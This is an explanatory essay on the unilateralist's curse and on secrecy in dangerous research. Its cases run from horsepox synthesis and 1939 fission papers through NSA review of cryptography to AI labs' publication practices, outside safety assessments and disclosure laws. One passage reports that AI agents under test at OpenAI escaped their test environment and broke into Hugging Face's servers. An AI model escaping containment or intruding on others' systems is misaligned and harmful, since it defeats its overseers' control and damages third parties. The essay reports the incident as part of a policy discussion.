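If each of 20 teams independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release a model, the chance that at least one releases it is about 64%. This can happen even if no team is selfish or reckless and their average judgement is correct, because the team with the most favourable view of release determines the outcome. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

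Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and none had revealed it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism because they thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. A court blocked their article but lifted the order after a newspaper published similar information, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

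In the fuller model of Bostrom and colleagues, each team estimates the value of a release, meaning its benefits minus its harms. The estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and the team goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The chance that a team wrongly approves a harmful release is then:

p = 1 − F(−V)

Here F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. Each team then has a 16% chance of approving the release. The chance that at least one team approves it is about 50% with four teams and 97% with 20. If the true value is −3, however, that chance is only about 3% even with 20 teams. The curse is therefore worst when the harm is about as large as the teams' uncertainty, and people are often very uncertain about new technology.

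Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If 20 people must all agree before a useful warning goes out, the most pessimistic of them decides whether it does.

### Sharing judgements, raising the bar and voting

Teams can begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning, as Connor Leahy did before deciding not to release a copy of GPT-2. But teams may not know who else has made the same discovery, and they may spread a dangerous result by describing it to find out. Teams may also disagree even after hearing the same facts.

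A team that cannot consult anyone can demand stronger evidence before it releases its work, by estimating the release's value on the assumption that every other team has considered it and decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much stricter a team should be if harmful and beneficial releases are equally common. With two teams, each should release only if its estimate of the value is above 0.54, rather than above zero. With four teams, the threshold is 1.

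In the example with four teams and a true value of −1, the stricter threshold lowers the chance of a release from 50% to 9%. It also lowers the chance of a release with a true value of +1, from almost certain to 94%. The online post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related argument that a group whose members can act alone need not suffer from the curse, because people who know they are fallible can allow for it. But they have to guess how many others are in the same position.

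Teams can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. A majority vote among five teams would approve the release with a value of −1 only about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one team would release it if each acted alone. If a vote is impossible, a team can predict the result of one and follow it. Where a law or an established procedure settles such questions, teams can follow that, although the same problem may arise between countries with different laws. Scientists can also set up a new procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

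It is less clear who should vote. A vote limited to the teams able to make a release excludes the people the release would affect. It also excludes any team that thought the research too dangerous to begin, which biases the vote towards release.

### Shared mistakes and silenced warnings

The 64% figure depends on the teams making independent mistakes. Real teams read the same papers, learn from the same teachers and often have the same reasons to publish. If the 20 teams fell into four groups whose members always agreed, the chance of a release would be 19%. If all 20 always agreed, it would be 5%, the same as for one team. Shared mistakes weaken the curse, but they also make voting less useful, because teams that share a mistake will vote the same way.

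Deference can also lead someone who is right to stay silent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so an imaginary vote would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether following their advice would have made history go better. Another online post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its case against them on this concession.

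"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" replies that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. Ellsberg's leak might also have won a vote that included the public. Earlier scholars were often too deferential, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, whereas modern science rewards originality and being first.

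The last reply is useful because it depends on the direction of the pressure people already face. An academic who will get credit for publishing an attack first has good reason to defer to more cautious colleagues. An employee whose company wants to keep a flaw quiet has much less reason to defer, especially to other employees. The employee can often warn the people at risk without publishing the dangerous details.

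### The synthesis of horsepox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, before a global vaccination campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, are allowed to keep the virus, and almost nobody is now immune. Horsepox, a related virus, doesn't infect people and may be extinct in nature. *Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus 2018* (Berger, 2024) reports that Canadian researchers told a World Health Organization committee in 2016 that they had made horsepox from synthetic DNA in six months for about $100,000.

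Ryan Noyce and David Evans of the University of Alberta did the experiments with modest funding from Tonix, a company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine. ScienceAlert reported that two journals rejected their paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

The researchers had considered the risk. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) report that they obtained their university's approval and a legal review, and that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. According to WORLD's *Home-grown smallpox*, a dual-use committee at the journal agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks.

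Noyce and Evans argued that talented scientists could already work out the method from published research, and that carrying it out still took advanced training and equipment. Thiel (2018) agreed in *Synthetic viruses* that earlier papers had described the individual steps. Thiel had an interest in the question, having been the horsepox paper's academic editor (Coyne 2018, *Horsepox*). But some biosecurity specialists, including DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, also thought the experiment only confirmed an ability that people already assumed existed.

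Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought the horsepox paper would help anyone trying to make smallpox, because it explained in one place how to overcome the practical difficulties. His *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) quotes the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who said the horsepox paper contained things "I wouldn't know how to do". Endy's remark is good evidence that the paper could teach even a highly skilled reader something, although others might have learned it elsewhere. Kevin Esvelt added in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that the paper's publication led journalists to spell out the implications, which spread the hazard further.

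Critics also doubted the benefits. Evans had said there was no other way to get the virus, according to NPR's *Did pox virus research put potential profits ahead of public safety* (2018). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its own strain. Noyce and Evans acknowledged that synthesis also gave them "commercial freedom to operate". In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) called the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. The vaccine was still experimental in August 2026, according to Infection Control Today (2026).

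The vaccine might still succeed, but developing it did not require publishing the method. This was Inglesby's best argument, and it makes full publication hard to justify. Noyce and Evans also made the wider point that governments should prepare for synthetic viruses, but to support it they only needed to report that they had made one.

Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the horsepox project was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The choice of journal fits the pattern, since authors need only one journal to accept their paper. If each journal independently had a 30% chance of accepting a risky paper, trying three would give a 66% chance of publication. The researchers' decision fits less well. They consulted several official bodies, and their project had a commercial sponsor, whereas the curse describes people acting purely for the common good.

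But the bodies they consulted may not all have considered the main danger, which was that readers in other countries would learn the method. A university safety office mostly checks whether a virus could escape from the laboratory. The WHO committee that oversees smallpox research was better placed to judge the risk from publication. Evans was a member, but according to Inglesby the committee heard about the experiment only after it was finished, and nobody asked for its approval.

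### Physicists and the fission papers

Physicists learned early in 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how a first attempt at this failed and a second succeeded.

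When Szilard first suggested secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In March, after Fermi and Szilard had both taken part in experiments showing that fission releases neutrons, Szilard and Edward Teller argued for withholding the results. Fermi still disagreed but went along with the majority, and the *Physical Review* agreed to delay the papers.

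Szilard's group then proposed that everyone keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted both that a bomb was possible and that the work could be kept secret.

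In Paris, Frédéric Joliot's team rejected the proposal. They believed in open science and expected leaks. They also feared that others would publish first and that losing the credit would cost them funding for nuclear power. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees with no authority, and Fermi had recently written to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. A mistaken press report also suggested that the Americans had already published.

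The refusal of one team, Joliot's, was enough to end the agreement. Joliot's next paper appeared on 22 April 1939 and estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research.

Szilard kept trying, and in 1940 he withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that pointed towards plutonium, the material later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. A senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded Fermi to keep the measurement secret.

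The decision not to publish Fermi's paper may have mattered a great deal. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Publication could have corrected their mistake. Weart says it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though Germany could have found the mistake without the paper or failed for other reasons.

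In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published work on the first step towards plutonium without noticing its connection to weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had a committee at the National Research Council, and journal editors agreed to send it papers on uranium. Its members reviewed the papers by post, approved the harmless ones and held back the rest, promising to publish them later under their original dates. Within weeks the committee had stopped all sensitive publication on fission in the United States, without any government involvement.

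Breit had authority that Szilard lacked, and only a few editors had to cooperate. He also preserved authors' claims to have made a discovery first. But the war probably made the largest difference. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The committee also asked physicists to stop publishing but not to stop their research, so its secrecy protected an American lead in building the bomb.

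### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s academics began publishing strong encryption methods, which the agency feared foreign governments would use. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting alone, warned a professional society that a conference on the subject might break arms-export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented research there anyway. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, then withdrew it after protests.

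The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, sought a law restricting publication, but the idea had no political support. Hellman had warned that a law would backfire because researchers would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Inman settled for a voluntary system.

In 1980 and 1981, a group of academics and one NSA lawyer designed a voluntary system for the NSA to review manuscripts before publication. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delay it wanted. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA, but they could still ignore the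 result. Davida, a member of the group, cast the only vote against the plan, fearing that it would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein thought the reviews worked because there were only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject, and few papers caused it concern. Wallerstein warned that other fields lacked these advantages.

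An incident in 1989 made the weakness of a voluntary system obvious. According to Xerox, the NSA had asked it not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox employee. A reviewer passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that Gilmore had broken no criminal law. Merkle disagreed with Gilmore's decision but could not reverse it.

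Accounts differ on how long the system lasted. Inman recalled that it lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that it was still in effect, had led to only a few requests for changes and seemed to have done no lasting damage to research. Both accounts could be true if the procedure still existed but fewer people used it.

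The NSA had found a stronger tool in export controls. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that these controls kept strong encryption out of many products even inside the United States, because companies didn't want to make separate versions for foreign customers. The government largely abandoned the controls in 2000, under pressure from internet commerce and freely shared software.

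Inman later said that there had been less damage than he had feared, because few people outside government wanted encryption at first. He also came to share Hellman's worry about poorly protected companies, and said that today he would ask how quickly strong encryption could become available. The NSA understood the danger of publication better than anyone, but its work made it likely to undervalue the benefits. Hellman regretted following his ego during the dispute, though he still thought most of his decisions were right.

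### Which conditions AI research shares

AI research partly resembles both fission research and cryptography. Training the strongest models takes enormous resources, so few companies can do it, much as few laboratories could study fission. Finding a new jailbreak is more like cryptography, since one person with an ordinary computer may be able to do it.

| | Fission, 1940 | Cryptography, early 1980s | Strongest AI models | Attacks on AI models |
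|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | A few laboratories and editors | A few dozen researchers | A few companies | Many researchers and hobbyists |
| Cost of entry | High | Low | Very high | Low |
| Reviewing body | A scientists' committee | The NSA, expert but not neutral | No shared body that reviews releases | Separate companies and conferences |
| Commercial interest | Hopes for nuclear power | Small, then rapidly growing | Very large | Moderate |

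The leading AI companies are few enough that they could reach an agreement, but each would give up far more money than Joliot would have. They also compete with developers of downloadable models that are only months behind. An agreement that left those developers out could fail as the first fission agreement did. The companies' internal release reviews cannot solve this, because a cautious decision at one company does not bind the others.

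Voluntary review of research on attacks on AI models would be difficult mainly because so many people work in the field. NeurIPS alone received more than 17,000 submissions in 2024, while the NSA's reviewers handled fewer than 100 papers a year. Voluntary review might still work for a narrow subject with few specialists, such as AI models trained on dangerous viruses. It would need expert reviewers, who should not work for an agency that benefits from the flaws it reviews or a company whose product the paper criticises.

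Breit's promise to publish delayed papers under their original dates would be easy to copy. It would not persuade a company that expects to earn billions from a model, but it could matter to a doctoral student who needs credit for a discovery. Szilard, who also worried about such people, suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they agreed not to publish.

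## How AI labs and safety researchers decide what to publish

An AI company can refuse its researchers permission to publish, whereas Szilard had to persuade other physicists one at a time to hold papers back. Few companies have published their rules for these decisions, so most of what outsiders know comes from departing staff, leaks and occasional official statements.

### Who approves a paper

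Google's process for reviewing research papers became widely known in December 2020 through a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google asked the authors, who included Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that internal reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Google said she resigned. Reuters reported that month that Google had added a review for sensitive topics, in which authors consulted legal, policy and public relations staff. It also reported that a manager had told one paper's authors to "strike a positive tone".

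In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that publishing research there had become harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, and DeepMind delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind refused to publish some papers, including some with sensitive information about its Gemini models. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the 2017 Google design behind most of today's language models.

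DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that under its new policy researchers learned early on what they could publish, according to *Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post on the report. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, as readily as before. Her doubt had some basis, since in 2024 DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code and released it for academic use six months later, after scientists protested.

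Other companies are strict too. Wasil and colleagues note that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. They add that companies also have commercial reasons to publish, since papers attract investors and talented researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind began losing more researchers to rivals at about the time it tightened its publication rules, and analysts at Zeki, which compiled the data, suspected a connection. But a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, so freedom to publish is unlikely to have been the main attraction for everyone who left.

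### Two reasons in one sentence

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report on the model's test scores and safety. The report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time but that safety would matter more later. OpenAI also planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing both reasons against the scientific value of openness.

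Each of the two reasons fits some details better than others. A description of the training method might help a careless rival build a similar model. A list of data sources would help the rival much less, but it would let outsiders look for copyrighted books or test questions in the training data. Because OpenAI gave both reasons for all the details it withheld, readers could not tell which ones it considered dangerous.

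For people who think advanced AI is dangerous in itself, the two reasons are harder to separate, because a competitor's progress is part of the danger. Wasil and colleagues argue that free sharing helps the least cautious developers most, another case of the unilateralist's curse. Secrecy could also give the leading companies more time for safety work, because fewer rivals would be close behind. Wasil and colleagues concede that this works only if the leaders are responsible, but a company that profits from secrecy is badly placed to judge whether it is responsible.

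The online post *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* praised DeepMind for drawing less attention to its advances, and advised people who insist on doing such research to work somewhere that can keep it private. A secret method is equally unavailable to reckless developers whether a company withholds it for commercial reasons or for safety, but the motive affects what else the company withholds.

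### Findings that embarrass the company

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind's researchers told the Financial Times it had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. Publishing such a comparison probably wouldn't help an attacker, and it would benefit customers and regulators. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. It may have had better grounds for that, since a researcher should normally warn the other company first, but this practice, known as coordinated disclosure, is supposed to end in publication.

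In December 2025, WIRED reported a similar complaint about OpenAI. People familiar with the work said the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that the team was drifting from research towards advocacy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as a leading developer of AI, also had to build solutions. A spokesperson said OpenAI had expanded its economic research under its first chief economist.

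Neither reply denies that managers consider how a finding will affect the company. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and researchers often rate their rejected papers higher than reviewers do. Nobody outside the companies has seen the papers. Still, the accounts from Google in 2020 and from DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025 describe the same kind of pressure, and they seem unlikely to all be wrong.

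### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how much safety researchers may tell outside experts before anything is ready to publish. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Mikita Balesni, another OpenAI researcher, also worked on the investigation.

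OpenAI dismissed both of them around the end of September, along with Jasmine Wang, a manager on its safety team. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). OpenAI later spoke of a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), and did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), but it did not describe the information or explain how anyone had mishandled it.

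Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in separate posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak reported that the reason OpenAI gave, in conversation but not in writing, was "the way I communicated with METR". The letter points out that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its rules as the work went on. Balesni had been discussing safety commitments with other companies, with the knowledge of senior staff and board members, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

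OpenAI gave Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting and, according to the letter, failed to remove the access when asked. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about its dismissal of three researchers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Their letter says OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. The members asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. The researchers maintain that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

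Security-minded people routinely use disappearing messages, so using them does not show that anyone shared a secret, though it would worry any employer that needs to know what information leaves the company. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken OpenAI rules about approved channels while believing that their managers had accepted these contacts. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing the rules in force at the time, without revealing the information itself.

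Korbak and colleagues similarly asked for a clear account of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Without one, a cautious employee will tell outsiders as little as possible, even about a danger those outsiders could help with.

### What outside assessors may publish

On 12 September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published its principles for such work ten days later, and they include time for the company to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would begin.

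*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms agreed by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, without payment from the company, examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect bad behaviour such as deception. Transluce controls the report's conclusions, but OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

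Transluce may tell readers if the removals affected its conclusions, and will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a further protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

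Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

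The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit, because outsiders have no other way to examine those models. The board's committee will see the results, which is better than having only the managers responsible for the models see them, but the committee has no obvious duty to tell the public.

### Telling caution from commercial secrecy

A company that withholds something for safety should be able to name the harm it fears, at least in general terms, and who might cause it. It can let someone outside its control read the material. It can also give a date or an event, such as the release of a patch, after which it will publish. None of these steps proves good faith, but a company that only wants to protect its profits or reputation will find it awkward to take all of them.

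| Withheld material | Stated reason | Outside check | End of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's size and training details | Competition and safety | OpenAI planned to consult third parties | None given |
| DeepMind's "strategic" papers | Competition, according to staff | None reported | Six months |
| Transluce's results on OpenAI's internal models | None given in Transluce's terms | The board's safety committee reads them | None given |
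| Software flaws that Anthropic finds | Users need time to install a patch | Security firms confirm many of them | A fixed deadline, with extensions |

An end date is weak evidence by itself. DeepMind's embargo ends after six months, but the best closed models are also roughly six months ahead of downloadable ones, so a paper may have lost much of its commercial value by then.

Looking at which findings are missing also helps. A review that screens only for misuse would withhold dangerous methods but not embarrassing results. Suppose a company finishes 20 studies of its own products, ten favourable and ten unfavourable. If it publishes nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones, 75% of its published studies will be favourable. Every paper may be accurate, but readers cannot detect the selection from the papers alone.

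Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) makes two proposals that would help reveal unpublished research, although it made them mainly with journals and conferences in mind. It proposes keeping a record of papers refused because of risk, with their subfields and the authors' institutions, and having researchers publish the results they expect before they begin a study. If a company announced its studies in advance, readers could count any that never appeared and ask why. The company could leave dangerous topics off the list, but that would hardly justify leaving off a study of how its products affect employment.

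Wasil and colleagues suggest that each lab set up a review board drawn from its safety and security teams, and have authors fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publication. The board would know more about misuse than a marketing department does, but its members would still be employees, and October's dismissals will not have made them more willing to insist on publishing work their company dislikes. An outside member with a right to record a public objection would make the board more credible.

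### Safety researchers who keep their own results secret

Some safety researchers withhold work because understanding how to control an AI system may also teach people how to build a stronger one. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it made an explicit decision to release them. Its director, Nate Soares, explained that the research might help with capabilities. Secrecy also let researchers follow an idea without worrying whether it would be safe to publish, and saved them the time of explaining unfinished work to outsiders.

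MIRI accepted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people and get useful criticism. Donors also had to trust an organisation whose work they could not see. Two years later Soares wrote that the secret research had largely failed. MIRI may have been right to be careful in 2018, when nobody knew how the work would turn out. But outsiders could not point out mistakes, and people who might try the same ideas could not learn in detail why they had failed. Once researchers abandon a line of work as useless, they have much less reason to keep it private.

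Conjecture, a London company, published a more detailed policy in 2022. Its co-founder Connor Leahy had earlier decided against releasing a copy of GPT-2. Staff classify information as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know a secret, while a defined group may share private information. The main concern is again anything that could speed up the development of powerful AI. The labels let colleagues discuss a risky idea without guessing who else may hear it, whereas OpenAI's researchers say they had to guess in 2026. Conjecture made its rules public while keeping its research private, and any AI company could do the same.

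The hardest cases have been in interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. Another group then used tests based on this ability to design H3, a language model architecture meant to be more efficient than the transformer. Safety research thus contributed in a small way to work on capabilities.

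In their 2023 online post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan favoured publishing by default and making exceptions case by case, for example by showing a risky result to other safety researchers first. Publication brings in academics and students who have no job at a large lab, and lets them correct mistakes in a young field. Soares argued the same year that interpretability would become more dangerous to publish as it became more successful, because people who understand a system well can usually improve it. He supported the research but wanted the field to be ready to stop sharing it.

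Both positions would withhold an insight that greatly improved capabilities, but they differ over whether anyone would recognise it in time. A reviewer in 2022 would probably have approved the induction heads paper, because its connection to H3 was clear only afterwards. A sensible rule might depend on how directly a result can be used. A method for detecting when a model is lying is worth publishing even if it has some commercial use. If a change makes training much cheaper, the fact that its author works on safety is not enough reason to publish it.

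### Tests with secret questions

Developers test whether their models could help someone make a weapon, and the test questions can themselves be hazardous. A good question about a failed laboratory procedure shows what tends to go wrong, and its answer explains how to fix it. Published questions can also end up in training data, which makes scores misleading.

One way to publish a test for hazardous knowledge is to ask about something related but less dangerous. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety and others released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They wrote questions about knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge, and removed the most sensitive ones before release. Anyone can run the test, so outsiders can check a developer's score. But a model may do well on the related questions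 without being able to help with a real attack.

Another approach is to publish a test's results but keep its questions private. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 44%. The test's developers described how they wrote and checked the questions, but shared the full set only with selected organisations. This let readers learn that a public model had outscored most experts without giving those readers the answers.

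Such a score is useful only if people trust whoever produced it. If a developer writes a secret test, runs it on its own model and declares the model safe, readers cannot tell whether the questions were too easy to reveal danger or so hard that every model would fail. A private test is much more convincing when an outside group writes it and runs it on several companies' models, because comparing the results shows whether the test distinguishes weak models from strong ones.

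The results may also be sensitive. Attackers could learn from a detailed table which model is best at each step of making a weapon. It is usually enough to publish the overall score, the score of human experts and the level at which the developer would add safeguards. If the developer withholds even those, the public can only take its word.

### Laws that require publication

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires some of this disclosure. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and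 say how much outside evaluators were involved.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the full version for five years. Requiring a justification is valuable because it separates commercial secrecy from safety, two motives that OpenAI combined in 2023. A company that invokes trade secrets can no longer present the same redaction as a safety precaution. The rule makes commercial secrecy easier to recognise but does not end it, because trade secrets remain a lawful reason to redact.

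SB 53 requires a public report only when a company releases a model. For models used internally, companies send summaries of their risk assessments to a state office, usually every three months, and the public does not see them. The law also bars companies from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to someone who tells an outside research group, which is what OpenAI's critics believe the October dispute was about.

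The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on reporting to the regulator than on publication. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks send the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

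European officials may therefore learn more about a model than Californians do, while the European public may learn less. A regulator with the full report can notice when a company has left an embarrassing result out of the summary, if it has enough expert staff to read the report closely. California relies more on outsiders to notice omissions. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the unredacted copy would be the obvious evidence.
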